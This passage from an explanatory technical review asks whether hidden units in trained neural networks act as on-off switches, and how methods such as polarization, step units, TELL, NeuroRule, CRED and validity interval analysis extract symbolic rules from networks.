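Sigmoid units remained in use as gates in recurrent networks. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) stores a set of values and multiplies them by gate outputs between 0 and 1. For each value, a forget gate controls how much to keep, an input gate how much to add, and an output gate how much to pass on. The designers thought of these gates as on or off, but used smooth curves so that the network could learn.

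Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, checked whether trained gates acted as on-off switches. They trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or in Linux source code. For each gate, they measured how often its output was below 0.1 and how often above 0.9 on the test set.

In the second and third layers, many gates were nearly binary. Some forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells could hold information for long periods. In the first layer, most gate outputs were not close to either 0 or 1. Karpathy and colleagues found this difference in all their models but had no explanation for it. Glorot and Bengio saw the reverse in their hyperbolic tangent networks, where the first layer saturated first.

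By contrast, *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018) reports that gate values in an ordinary LSTM trained to translate German into English were spread fairly evenly, with no clear concentration near 0 or 1. Karpathy and colleagues studied a different task and plotted each gate separately, whereas this study pooled the values of many gates. Even so, we can't assume that gates become switches just because their designers intended it.

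Saturation can also change with the length of the input. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) applied the same limits of 0.1 and 0.9 to a smaller recurrent network. A few of the network's gates were above 0.9 more often as expressions grew longer. Someone who checks such a gate only on short inputs might therefore misjudge how it behaves on long ones.

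The limit of 0.9 is also loose for a forget gate, because the gate's effect compounds over time. If the gate stays at 0.9 for ten steps, only 35% of the stored value remains, so the rule "keep the value" describes one step reasonably well but ten steps poorly. At 0.99, about 90% remains after ten steps.

### Multiplying every weight by 1,000

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) came closer to a direct test in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*. They define a saturated network as the limit a network approaches as all its weights are multiplied by an ever larger number. For sigmoid units, this is equivalent to steepening every curve until it becomes a step. To approximate the limit, they multiplied the weights by 1,000 and compared the internal values of the original and scaled networks.

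They did this with transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, using 100 sentences. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two sets of values, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In the final layer, similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet but only 0.65 for RoBERTa, which had reached 0.94 one layer earlier. Smaller models that they trained themselves reached 1.00. Before training, similarity was close to 0 for every model type except T5, and training raised it for all of them.

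Trained networks probably become saturated because their weights grow during training. In T5, the overall size of the weights grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. Merrill and colleagues prove that if all the weights keep growing at the same rate, the network approaches its saturated version. They also suggest that RoBERTa is more saturated than BERT, which has a similar design, because RoBERTa trained for longer.

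In T5 and XLNet, similarity was higher in the later layers. This surprised Merrill and colleagues, who note that one might expect errors to compound with depth. The result fits the earlier arithmetic, in which saturated layers shrink errors, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

These results do not mean that transformers consist of on-off units. Much of the saturation in them concerns attention, which determines how much each word draws on the others. A saturated attention head uses only the highest-scoring word, or the average of the words that tie for the highest score. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by 1,000 multiplies its output by 1,000, so the unit never becomes a switch. A cosine of 0.9 still leaves an angle of about 26 degrees, and the comparison does not count how many of the model's answers would change.

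No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made that count for a current network by replacing its hidden activations with on or off values and changing nothing else, so we don't know how much such a network would lose.

### More than two levels

Even a unit whose outputs cluster tightly may not be a switch, because the outputs may form more than two clusters. *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes a network that Berkeley and his colleagues trained to judge simple logical arguments. It had 14 inputs, ten hidden units and three outputs, and it learned from 576 examples.

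Researchers ran every example through the trained network and plotted each hidden unit's outputs as dots along a line. For many units, the dots formed separate bands. The researchers then looked for features that all the examples in a band shared, such as an input that always had the same value.

One hidden unit had three bands of 192 examples each, and each band corresponded to the logical connective in the argument's first sentence:

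| Average output | Connective |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | or |
| 0.11 | if … then |
| 0.82 | not both … and |

Cutting this unit's output at 0.5 would keep "not both … and" separate but merge the other two connectives, which a difference of only 0.08 had separated completely. Saturation measures would do little to reveal this, since 0.03 and 0.11 are both close to the lower end of the output range.

Other units were harder to interpret. In one, 456 of the 576 examples fell into a band near 0 and shared no consistent feature. But combinations of bands could still be informative. All the valid arguments of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same combination of bands across the ten hidden units.

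The network used value units, whose output follows a bell-shaped curve and is highest when the weighted sum is near a particular value. Berkeley notes that the method was designed for value units, so sigmoid units may not form such clear bands. The bands also show only that a unit's output contains the information, and later units might ignore it. One could check this by changing every 0.03 to 0.11 and seeing whether any of the network's answers change.

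## Can training make hidden units saturate?

One can change a network so that its hidden units rarely take intermediate values. The mildest change is to steepen each unit's sigmoid. Stronger changes include penalizing intermediate activations, retraining the whole network, or building it from units that can output only a few values. All of these make rules easier to extract, but the rules then describe the changed network.

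### Steepening the curve

Towell and Shavlik raise the sigmoid's slope to 5 or more late in the process, while MofN retrains the thresholds with the weights fixed. If the weights could change too, the links in a group would no longer share the single weight that an M-of-N rule needs.

Once the weak links are removed, the example unit has three weights of 6.1 and a threshold of 10.9. At a slope of 1, it fails the saturation condition whatever its threshold, because three equal weights would each have to be at least about 8.4. At a slope of 5, its weights act like weights of 30.5, and it meets the condition without a change in threshold. Retraining can then widen the margin by moving the threshold. The sum for two true conditions exceeds 10.9 by only 1.3, while a threshold of 9.15, halfway between the sums for one and two true conditions, would leave a margin of 3.05 on either side.

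With its weights frozen, though, this unit can only compute "1 of 3", "2 of 3" or "3 of 3", or stay always on or always off. If the next layer depends on a different output from it, moving the threshold can't help. In the four-input network, which had this problem, a new output threshold restored the original answers after steepening, but the extracted rule was still wrong.

A steep curve also makes it harder for backpropagation to correct a unit whose sum is far from its threshold. When the sum is 3 away, the curve's derivative is 0.045 with a slope parameter of 1 but only about 0.0000015 with a slope parameter of 5. An example that puts the unit that far on the wrong side of its threshold therefore barely changes the unit's weights. This is probably tolerable for MofN, because it starts from a network that has already learned the task.

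### A steep curve from the start

*Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Al Iqbal, 2011) describes a method, HERETIC, that uses a steep sigmoid throughout training, with a recommended slope above 100. At a slope of 100, a unit's output lies between 0.1 and 0.9 only if its weighted input sum is within 0.022 of the threshold, so rounding the output to 0 or 1 rarely changes it much.

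HERETIC then runs the training examples through the network and records each unit's inputs and outputs. It uses C4.5 to build a decision tree for each unit, turns the trees into rules, and substitutes the rules into one another until only the network's inputs remain. A standard program for simplifying logical formulas shortens the result. HERETIC does not search through sets of weights, so it avoids Subset's exponential running time.

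The steeper curve multiplies the changes that backpropagation makes to the weights. Al Iqbal compensated by cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each change, to 0.002. With a slope of 100, this gives an overall rate of 0.2. But a network with a slope of 100 is the same as an ordinary network with weights and thresholds 100 times as large, so a starting weight of 0.05 acts like one of 5. Many units therefore begin training near the ends of their range, where they learn slowly.

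The networks still learned. They had one or two hidden layers, and Al Iqbal tested them on seven problems, averaging over 20 repetitions:

| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 94.8% | 94.8% | 99.4% |
| Breast cancer | 95.6% | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| Heart disease | 87.8% | 85.3% | 99.1% |
| Congressional voting | 96.4% | 96.5% | 99.3% |
| MONK's 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
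| MONK's 2 | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| MONK's 3 | 100% | 99.4% | 99.2% |

Fidelity is high throughout, but the figures for heart disease can't both describe the same examples. The rules were 2.5 points less accurate than the network but disagreed with it on only 0.9% of examples, and each disagreement can change the number of correct answers by at most one. Perhaps Al Iqbal measured fidelity on the training examples and accuracy on new ones, in which case fidelity on new examples was lower than the figure in the table.

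Every network in the table used a steep curve, so the results don't show how much steepness reduced accuracy. Alexander and Mozer's networks, which used an ordinary curve and no hidden units, came within one point of Al Iqbal's accuracy on promoters and voting. This is weak evidence that the reduction was small on these tasks, because the two groups trained and tested their networks differently. Training the same networks at slopes of 1, 5 and 100 would have shown how large the reduction was.

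### Penalizing intermediate activations

A penalty leaves the curve alone and makes intermediate outputs expensive. Masumi Ishikawa proposed one in 1996 under the name "hidden-unit clarification". For hidden outputs h between 0 and 1, it adds to the training error

c × (sum over hidden units of the smaller of h and 1 − h)

The penalty for one unit is 0.5 at an output of 0.5, 0.1 at an output of 0.9, and zero at an output of 0 or 1. The constant c sets the trade-off between reducing prediction error and pushing the units' outputs towards 0 or 1.

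At a slope of 1, Ishikawa's penalty pushes a unit's sum away from the threshold with a force of c × h(1 − h). This force is strongest at the midpoint, where Alexander and Mozer's penalty, 1 − o², exerts none. Ishikawa's penalty is therefore even more likely to push units towards on or off too early, so it seems safer to add it in a second round of training.

How much the penalty reduces accuracy depends on whether the network has another way to solve the task. In the four-input network, where each hidden unit reads only two of the inputs, a c large enough to turn both units into switches would cause at least two errors on the 16 input patterns. But if each hidden unit could read all four inputs, one switch could compute "at least 2 of 4" by itself, and the penalty need not reduce accuracy.

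Ishikawa (2000) later described another rule-extraction method, successive regularization, which finds a few dominant rules first and the exceptions afterwards. It explained data on mushrooms, promoters and irises with fewer and smaller rules. That result is for the whole method, so it can't show what the 1996 penalty contributes.

Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers*, ran a more useful test, training networks with and without a penalty of this kind. Their networks pass each real-valued input through a logistic unit of its own, which turns it into something close to true or false. The penalty on that unit's output h is its entropy:

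−h ln h − (1 − h) ln(1 − h)

This is 0.69 at the midpoint, 0.33 at 0.9 and zero at the ends. The task had five inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer was "yes" if x1 exceeded 0.5 and either x2 exceeded 0.2 or x3 exceeded 0.7. A second term in the training error encouraged the network to turn on exactly one of its two outputs. These are averages over 15 runs, with the standard error of the fidelity:

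| Terms in the training error | Network accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty and one-output term | 96.8% | 97.8 ± 0.4% |
| Entropy penalty only | 96.4% | 93.9 ± 2.4% |
| One-output term only | 93.4% | 95.1 ± 1.4% |
| Neither | 94.7% | 96.0 ± 1.2% |

The penalty improved accuracy in both comparisons, by 3.4 points with the one-output term and 1.7 without it. It probably helped because the correct rule consists of sharp cutoffs, so inputs that are nearly true or false suit it. The penalty might reduce accuracy on a task where the answer depends on how large an input is.

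The penalty's effect on fidelity is less clear. It raised fidelity by 2.7 points with the one-output term and lowered it by 2.1 points without that term, but the decrease is smaller than its margin of error. The task was also simple for the penalized units, since each had only one input. The penalty may do more harm to hidden units that combine many inputs.

### Polarizing a whole network

Of the work on making hidden units saturate, the 2017 study by González and colleagues comes closest to asking whether a single threshold per unit is then enough. They used hyperbolic tangent units. For each hidden unit, they took the absolute value of its output and averaged it over all the examples. Calling this average r, and the target t, the penalty for the unit is

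t ln(t/r) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − r))

They set the target t to 0.99, so the penalty is about 0.64 when r is 0.5, 0.07 when r is 0.9, and zero when r reaches t. A similar penalty with a target near zero is a known way to keep most units inactive.

Because the formula uses an average, it gives the same result for a unit that always outputs 0.9 or −0.9 as for one that is fully on or off for 90% of examples and exactly at the midpoint for the rest. The first unit is easy to read as a switch, but a rule that treats the second as a switch would be arbitrary on a tenth of the examples.

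González and colleagues multiplied the sum of these penalties by a weight and added it to the training error. They started the weight at 0 and raised it by 0.1 at a time, retraining the network after each increase in blocks of 1,000 passes through the data. If accuracy fell, they restored the last saved version and stopped. Because this protects accuracy, the main downside of polarization is that some units never fully saturate.

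The procedure was tested on 20 Boolean functions with between six and fourteen inputs. Nineteen of them joined random groups of inputs with alternating ANDs and ORs, sometimes negating a group. The other was the parity function on eight inputs, which is true when an odd number of them are on. Each network had three hidden layers, with 16, 9 and 2 units when there were eight inputs. Training used every possible combination of inputs and continued until the network got all of them right.

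The study left some networks unchanged and pruned others. Pruning removed connections one at a time, retrained the network after each removal, and kept the change if accuracy had fallen by no more than 1%. A third set of networks were polarized and then pruned with the penalty still in force. No networks were polarized without also being pruned, so the study can't isolate the effect of polarization alone.

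González and colleagues then extracted rules with their version of DeepRED. In one condition, C4.5 could cut each hidden unit's output at any value, any number of times. In the other, it could cut only at 0, the midpoint.

### When one cut per unit was enough

With the full set of inputs, restricting the cuts to the midpoint did not significantly reduce accuracy in the polarized and pruned networks, but it clearly reduced accuracy in the networks that González and colleagues had pruned without polarizing.

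Pruning had spread the activations more evenly across the range. González and colleagues think that pruning packed the network's logic into fewer units, each of which then needed more levels. That makes sense, because two on-off units can distinguish four cases, while a single unit needs four different outputs to do the same. Pruning therefore leaves less of the network to read, but the remaining units are harder to treat as switches.

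Polarization moved activations closer to the ends of the range, but González and colleagues could then remove far fewer connections. They don't test why, but it is probably partly because saturated units adapt slowly when a connection is removed. At an output of 0.99, a hyperbolic tangent unit has a slope of only 0.02, compared with 1 at the midpoint. Three such units in a row multiply the backpropagated signal by about 0.000008, ignoring the weights. The polarization penalty also opposed any adjustment that needed an intermediate activation.

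The untouched networks also had no significant loss of accuracy with a single cut per unit, although they hadn't been trained to push their units towards the ends of their range. The study therefore shows that polarization can undo damage done by pruning, but not that an ordinary network needs polarizing before one cut per unit is enough.

The size of the networks may explain this. Six inputs give only 64 possible input combinations, while the twelve on-off units in the first hidden layer can form 4,096 patterns. If cutting one unit's value at 0 loses useful information, a tree can often recover it from another unit. DeepRED also fits each tree to the cut values, so it can compensate for the rounding. A method like Subset can't compensate this way because it derives rules directly from the weights.

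The tasks also helped, because every input was exactly 0 or 1 and every function had an exact description in true-or-false terms. That isn't guaranteed for a network that estimates a medical risk from age and blood pressure. González and colleagues say that one can't assume every network will stay accurate when its units become fully on or off.

A drawback could also have gone undetected, because a comparison over 20 functions can easily miss a small difference. González and colleagues dropped a function from a comparison if extraction took more than 24 hours, used more than 5,000 megabytes of memory, or could not produce any rules with one cut per unit. At least one run failed for three of the functions, including parity. Leaving out functions because one cut did not work makes one cut look better than it was.

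One of their extracted rule sets also shows that polarization did not always leave two levels. The function was "(x1 and x3 and x5) or (x2 and not x0 and not x3 and not x4 and not x5)". In the polarized and pruned network, one second-layer unit was at or below −0.99 when the first half was true, above 0.88 when the second half was true, and between those values when neither was. A cut at 0 couldn't separate those three cases. When the cuts could be placed freely, the rules were at least easy to follow, because each rule for a first-layer unit named at most two inputs, compared with up to five in the original network.

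González and colleagues also extracted rules from only some of the inputs and tested them on the rest. Using a quarter of the inputs and one cut per unit, the rules from polarized and pruned networks beat C4.5 trained directly on the same inputs for 16 of 19 functions. The networks had been trained on the correct answers to the test inputs and C4.5 had not, so the comparison is unfair to C4.5, but it does show that the hidden units contained usable logic. Rules from networks that were neither polarized nor pruned were not significantly better than C4.5's. Rules from networks that were pruned but not polarized beat C4.5 on 16 of 20 functions when the cuts were free, so most of the gain seems to come from pruning. None of the retraining made the rules generalize on parity.

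### Rules for a different network

Polarization changes the weights, so a rule that matches the retrained network may not match the original. This hardly mattered in the 2017 tests, because the networks were right on every possible input before retraining, and a retrained network that is still right on all of them computes the same function. Pruning allowed a small loss of accuracy. With 14 inputs, a 1% loss could change the answer in 163 of the 16,384 possible cases.

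On real data, nobody can check every input, and two equally accurate networks can make different mistakes. Rules that closely match the new network can therefore match the old one poorly, as happened with the steepened four-input network.

One remedy is to also measure how often the two networks agree. If they give the same answer on 97% of examples and the rules match the new network on 98%, the rules must match the original network on at least 95%. Comparing the rules with the original network directly would be simpler.

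None of this is a problem if the retrained network replaces the original, but it is a problem for someone who needs to explain decisions the original has already made.

### Building units with steps

One can use step units, which output only two values, instead of pushing sigmoid units towards the ends of their range. Step units are hard to train by gradient descent because the slope of a step function is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

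Bologna and Hayashi (2017), in *Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks*, describe two designs. In the older one, each unit in the first hidden layer reads a single input and outputs exactly 0 or 1, so it acts as a test such as "blood pressure is above 140". Bologna trained these networks by simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the weights, keeps those that help, and sometimes accepts one that doesn't so that the search can escape a poor solution. The method needs no gradient, but it is slow.

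The newer design, DIMLP, replaces the single step with a staircase of 50 smaller steps. The staircase follows the logistic curve from −5 to 5 in steps 0.2 wide, so its output is never more than about 0.05 from the curve's. A first-layer unit therefore compares its input with up to 50 cut-off values instead of one.

Only the first hidden layer has steps. The later layers use ordinary sigmoid units, and rule extraction doesn't have to treat these as switches. While an input moves between two neighbouring cut-off values, the first layer's outputs stay the same, so the later layers' outputs also stay the same, even though their units are graded. The network therefore gives one fixed answer inside each box that the cut-off values mark out, and a rule such as "x1 is above 0.3 and x2 is below 0.7" can describe a box exactly.

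The number of boxes can become unmanageable. Two inputs with 50 cut-off values each give 51 × 51, or 2,601 boxes, and every further input can multiply the total by 51. The extraction method therefore relies on the training examples to find the cut-off values at which the network's answer changes. The extracted rules match the network on all of the training examples by design, but may not match it on new ones.

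Bologna and Hayashi trained networks to tell handwritten fives from eights, using 11,272 images, and tested them on 1,866 others. They compared a deep network, which had four hidden layers, with an ensemble of smaller networks that each learned from a different random sample of the images:

| | Ensemble | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy of rules | 98.2% | 96.1% |
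| Fidelity on new images | 98.8% | 96.4% |
| Number of rules | 262 | 879 |

The deep network was very accurate even with the staircase. The drawback was that the rules were numerous and disagreed with the network on about 67 of the new images. When Bologna and Hayashi trained on only the first 1,000 images and stopped early, they needed about a thirteenth as many rules, but the rules' accuracy fell to 93.7%.

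In diagnosing thyroid disease, a task with 21 inputs, the loss of accuracy was much smaller. Five rules extracted from an ensemble of three networks were 99.5% accurate on new cases. Nearly 93% of the cases were normal, though, so always answering "normal" would already do well.

### Training through a step

To train a network with the staircase function, Bologna and Hayashi use a surrogate gradient, which they calculate as if every unit had a smooth logistic curve. They use the staircase only to measure the error that decides when to stop training.

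With 50 steps, the stepped function and the smooth one are nearly the same, so a direction that lowers the error for one usually lowers it for the other. With a single step, they can differ by almost 0.5 near the threshold, and a change that improves the smooth version may do nothing to the real network or make it worse. Networks with fully binary hidden units rely on this rougher kind of surrogate. They learn well in practice, but a small enough change in the calculated direction is no longer guaranteed to lower the error.

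Bologna and Hayashi also add a constant of 0.01 to the steepness so that saturated units keep learning. This doubles the steepness at an output of 0.99, from about 0.01 to 0.02, but hardly changes it at 0.5.

The Rule-based Representation Learner, another design that Ragno and colleagues discuss, keeps a discrete version of the network to give answers and a continuous version for training. A procedure called gradient grafting measures the error in the discrete version's answers and uses the continuous version to calculate how the weights should change. Training can therefore account for mistakes that appear only after rounding.

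### TELL

Ragno and colleagues' own design, the Transparent Explainable Logic Layer (TELL), keeps the sigmoid but allows no negative weights, so turning on an input can never turn off a unit. To allow for conditions such as "not x1", the layer also receives 1 − x1 as a separate input.

AIhub's *TELL* (2025), a short account of the method, gives an example with weights of 5, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 2.5. The first input exceeds the threshold alone, and the other two exceed it together, so the rule is "x1 or (x2 and x3)". TELL finds such rules by sorting the weights and looking for the smallest sets whose sum exceeds the threshold. It is much like Subset without the negative links, and its running time is still exponential in the worst case.

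For a single layer with inputs of exactly 0 or 1, the rule is exact whether or not the unit saturates. Ragno and colleagues include a slope setting that makes the sigmoid steeper, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

Stacking layers brings the problem back. Suppose x2 and x3 in the example are hidden units with outputs of 0.6, and x1 is off. Both count as true, so the rule is true, but the sum is only 2.4, which is below the unit's threshold. Ragno and colleagues say that the rules of several layers can be joined by substitution. That is only safe if the lower layer's outputs are close enough to 0 or 1, which non-negative weights don't ensure. They used two stages on one data set, about democracy in 202 countries, but measured only the second stage's rules.

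They compared TELL with several other networks designed for rule extraction. One of them, called ψ, uses ordinary sigmoid layers and a penalty that shrinks the weights, and prunes every unit to the same number of inputs. Its rules come from a truth table built after training. The fidelity here is an F1 score, which balances how often a rule is right when it is true against how many of the network's positive answers it catches, so it isn't comparable with the fidelity figures for other methods:

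| Task | TELL, accuracy | TELL, fidelity | ψ, accuracy | ψ, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival in intensive care | 79.3% | 96.2% | 76.6% | 58.4% |
| Features of democracy | 92.5% | 97.6% | 91.1% | 60.3% |
| Odd or even digits | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 69.6% |
| Bird species | 92.4% | 98.0% | 92.2% | 75.4% |

The ψ networks resemble the networks that González and colleagues pruned without polarizing. Both lost connections, and nothing pushed their remaining units towards the ends of their range. Shrinking the weights would make the units even less like switches. That could explain the low fidelity, but the truth tables may be part of the cause. The comparison can't separate the two effects.

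TELL lost almost no accuracy on these tasks. It lost more when Ragno and colleagues used it as the last layer of an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with learned examples. The original classifier was 84.8% accurate on bird species, and the version with TELL was 82.3% accurate. A less constrained logic network was also 84.8% accurate, but the fidelity of its rules was 75.6%, compared with 95.2% for TELL.

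TELL's fidelity falls short of 100% partly because the network has several outputs. Each output has its own rule, and on a given example two rules may be true, or none, while the network picks the output with the highest value. Ragno and colleagues report that the rules matched the layer perfectly when they checked one output at a time. Ragno's follow-up, *Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification Using Logic*, uses TELL to model the decisions of networks that classify graphs.

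### Choosing between logic gates

Logic-gate networks go further and drop weighted sums. After training, each unit takes two inputs and computes one of the 16 possible Boolean functions of them, such as AND, OR or exclusive-or. The trained network is already a logic circuit, so it doesn't need a separate rule-extraction step.

Backpropagation can't train a discrete choice among 16 gates, so during training each unit computes a weighted mixture of all of them. The gates also have smooth versions. For example, AND becomes a × b, and OR becomes a + b − a × b. When training ends, each unit keeps the gate with the largest weight and drops the rest. The accuracy the network loses at this step is called its discretization gap.

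The gap arises, for example, in a unit that is 60% AND and 40% OR during training and becomes a pure AND afterwards. Both versions output 1 if both inputs are on and 0 if both are off. If only one is on, AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the mixture outputs 0.4, while the finished unit outputs 0. Networks of this kind often score a class by adding up the outputs of many final gates. If 100 such gates each had one input on, the score would be 40 during training and 0 afterwards.

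This resembles the problem of the half-on hidden unit, except that the uncertainty is about which rule the unit follows, and it can remain even when every input is exactly 0 or 1. If each of the 100 gates were 99% AND, each would output 0.01 in the same case, and their outputs would add up to 1 instead of 40. The gap therefore shrinks as each gate gets closer to 100% one rule.

Training can encourage each unit to use a single gate, with methods much like those that make units saturate. It can exaggerate the differences between a unit's 16 gate weights, as a steeper sigmoid exaggerates a unit's sum. It can also pick one gate per unit when running the network and use the mixture only to calculate the gradient, which is another surrogate. If it picks gates at random in proportion to their weights, a unit with no dominant gate keeps changing its output. This raises the error, which pushes training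 to settle on one gate before it ends.

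## How can rules be extracted without the assumption, and at what cost?

Steeper curves, penalties and step units all change a network to make its rules easier to extract. If the network can't be changed, the extraction method must handle intermediate activations. It can allow each hidden unit more than two levels, track ranges of values through the network, or ignore the hidden units.

### A few levels instead of two

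Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, give each hidden unit as many levels as it seems to need. Their method trains a network, prunes it and runs the training examples through it. It then sorts each hidden unit's outputs into clusters:

1. The first example's output starts a cluster.
2. Each later output joins the nearest cluster if it lies within a chosen distance. Otherwise it starts a new one.
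3. The average of each cluster replaces all the outputs in it.
4. If these averages make the network's accuracy fall too far, the method starts again with a smaller distance.

Lu and colleagues demonstrate this on artificial records of people, with attributes such as age, salary and commission. The task is to recognise Group A:

| Age | Salary range for Group A |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
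| 40 to 59 | 75,000 to 125,000 |
| 60 and over | 25,000 to 75,000 |

They coded the attributes as 86 inputs of 0 or 1 and trained a network with four hidden units on 1,000 records. Pruning removed one hidden unit and all but 17 of the 386 links. The remaining units use the hyperbolic tangent, so their midpoint is 0. With a clustering distance of 0.6, their outputs formed these levels:

| Hidden unit | Levels |
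|---|---|
| h1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| h2 | 0, 1 |
| h3 | −1, 0.24, 1 |

Every unit has a level at or near the midpoint, where reading it as a switch is most arbitrary.

The levels give 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. Lu and colleagues calculated the network's output for each one and found that three rules cover all the combinations that lead to Group A:

- h2 = 0 and h3 = −1
- h1 = −1 and h2 = 1 and h3 = −1
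- h1 = −1 and h2 = 0 and h3 = 0.24

They then worked out which inputs produce each level and substituted those conditions into the rules. In the last rule, h1 = −1 because the person earns commission, h2 = 0 because the person is under 40 and earns less than 100,000, and h3 = 0.24 adds the condition that the salary is at least 50,000. Only people with salaries below 75,000 earn commission in these data, so the rule covers people under 40 who earn between 50,000 and 75,000.

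This rule depends on the middle level of h3. The network's output for Group A is 0.93 when h3 is 0.24, but 0.11 when h3 is 1. Reading 0.24 as fully on would therefore put all these people in the wrong group. They make up a sixth of Group A, since ages and salaries are spread evenly. With the middle level included, the final four rules match the definition of Group A exactly. C4.5, trained directly on the records, produced eight rules for Group A and still got some of it wrong.

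The main drawback is the number of combinations. Four hidden units give 16 combinations with two levels each and 81 with three. Lu and colleagues kept the number small by pruning the network heavily, for as long as accuracy stayed above 90%, so their rules describe the pruned network. On a harder grouping, that network was 92.9% accurate on new records, and one of the five rules extracted from it was right for only 78% of the 503 test records it covered. *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (Kamruzzaman and Hasan, 2010) also clusters the hidden units' outputs, but starts with one hidden unit and adds more only as needed.

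The clusters can also depend on the order of the examples. Suppose a unit outputs 0, 0.5 and 1, and the distance is 0.6. If 0 comes first, 0.5 joins it and 1 starts a second cluster. If 0.5 comes first, all three outputs end up in one cluster. The accuracy check can detect a bad clustering only if the clustering causes mistakes on the examples used for the check.

### Letting a decision tree choose the cuts

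NeuroRule forms clusters from a unit's outputs without considering which differences affect the answer. CRED (Sato and Tsukimoto, 2001), which DeepRED extends, instead uses C4.5 to choose the cuts that best separate the network's answers.

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, explain CRED with a small example. The first tree predicts the network's answer from its hidden units and gives one rule for class 1:

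h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6

If h2 is on and h1 outputs 0.55, this rule gives class 1. A cut at 0.5 would count h1 as on and give class 2.

Another tree then translates each condition into conditions on the network's inputs, as in DeepRED. In the example, h2 exceeds 0.5 if the first input is above 0.5, or if the second input has the value a or b.

A decision tree can split a hidden unit's output range at several points, so it can separate outputs that are close together, such as the 0.03 and 0.11 that stood for different connectives in Berkeley's logic network. NeuroRule would merge these two values if its merging distance were 0.6, while CRED, which uses decision trees, could split between them if the difference helped to predict the answer.

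C4.5 chooses the cuts from examples, so a cut that separates them perfectly may be slightly wrong for new inputs. CRED does not need units to be on or off, but it does not guarantee that its rules match the network everywhere.

### The nearest Boolean function

*Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks* (Tsukimoto, 1997) replaces each unit with its nearest Boolean function. The method requires no special training and works with any unit whose output only rises, or only falls, as its weighted sum increases.

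The Boolean function nearest to a unit is the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between its values and the unit's outputs, taken over every combination of true and false inputs. The function's value can be chosen separately for each combination, so the sum is smallest when the function is 1 wherever the unit outputs at least 0.5, and 0 everywhere else.

For a sigmoid unit, this is the Boolean reading again. In the four-input network, the nearest Boolean function to h1 is "x1 and x2", which leads to the same wrong rule as before. Tsukimoto's method can therefore produce a rule even when units are not close to 0 or 1, but the rule can still be wrong if the rounding changes the next layer's result.

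The nearest Boolean function can be far from the unit it approximates, as an example in Tsukimoto's 2002 patent, *Method, apparatus and storage medium configured to analyze predictive accuracy*, shows. The unit has five inputs, with weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05, and a threshold of 0.5. Its nearest function is "x1 or (x2 and x3 and x4)". The weighted sum ranges from 0 to 1.25, so the output stays between 0.38 and 0.68. The rule correctly gives which side of the midpoint the output is on, but the output never comes close to 0 or 1, as a switch's would.

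The patent also describes a network with four hidden units that has learned exclusive-or. The first hidden unit becomes "x and not y" and the second becomes "y and not x". These two are enough to express exclusive-or, so Tsukimoto concludes that one could remove the other two hidden units.

The extracted rule is right about the whole network, but the weights in the patent show that the Boolean description is wrong about which units the network needs. When both inputs are off, the first two hidden units output 0.30 and 0.25, which both round to 0. Their weights to the output unit are 5.22 and 5.24, so together they contribute 2.87, which is above the output unit's threshold of 2.19. Without the other two hidden units, the network's output would be 0.66 and it would compute "not both" instead of exclusive-or. The third hidden unit, which has a weight of −4.88 to the output unit, cancels the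 leftover signal from the first two.

Finding the exact nearest function takes 2^n calculations for n inputs. Tsukimoto's faster version looks for short combinations of conditions first and stops at a chosen length. Liu and colleagues point out that it may miss a function if the limit is too small and take too long if it is large. The rules can also be long. For a unit that is on when at least two of five inputs are on, Tsukimoto's method lists all ten pairs.

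### Proving rules with ranges

Thrun's method, validity interval analysis, replaces "on" and "off" with a range of possible outputs for each unit. To prove a rule, it tries to find a contradiction in the opposite claim:

1. Limit the inputs to the ranges that the rule allows.
2. Assume that the network gives a different answer from the rule.
3. Calculate which ranges of hidden outputs are compatible with both, working forwards and backwards through the layers and narrowing the ranges each time.
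4. If no possible values remain, the rule is true of the network.

The calculations use linear programming, a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when its variables must satisfy linear constraints.

In the four-input network, the output is on when h1 + h2 exceeds 0.75. The Boolean reading missed the rule "if x1 and x3, then on", but bounding the hidden outputs proves it. When x1 and x3 are 1 and x2 and x4 take any values from 0 to 1, both hidden outputs lie between 0.401 and 0.599. Their sum is therefore at least 0.80, so the output must be on.

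To find a rule, Thrun starts with a single example, whose exact values form a rule that is easy to prove. He then widens these values into ranges, a little at a time, and keeps each change if the method can still prove the rule.

He tested this on a network that had learned how the position of a robot arm depends on the angles of its five joints. The rules had to separate safe angles from those that would make the arm hit the table. One starting position gave a very general rule: the arm is safe if the second angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third is at most 27.3 degrees. This rule dropped eight of the ten original limits and covered 17.1% of all possible positions.

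Most rules covered much less:

| Number of rules | Share of the input space covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The last 9,000 rules added only 22.8 percentage points. Each rule describes a box in the space of joint angles, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved. The boxes near the boundary have to be very small, and no finite number of them can fill the space.

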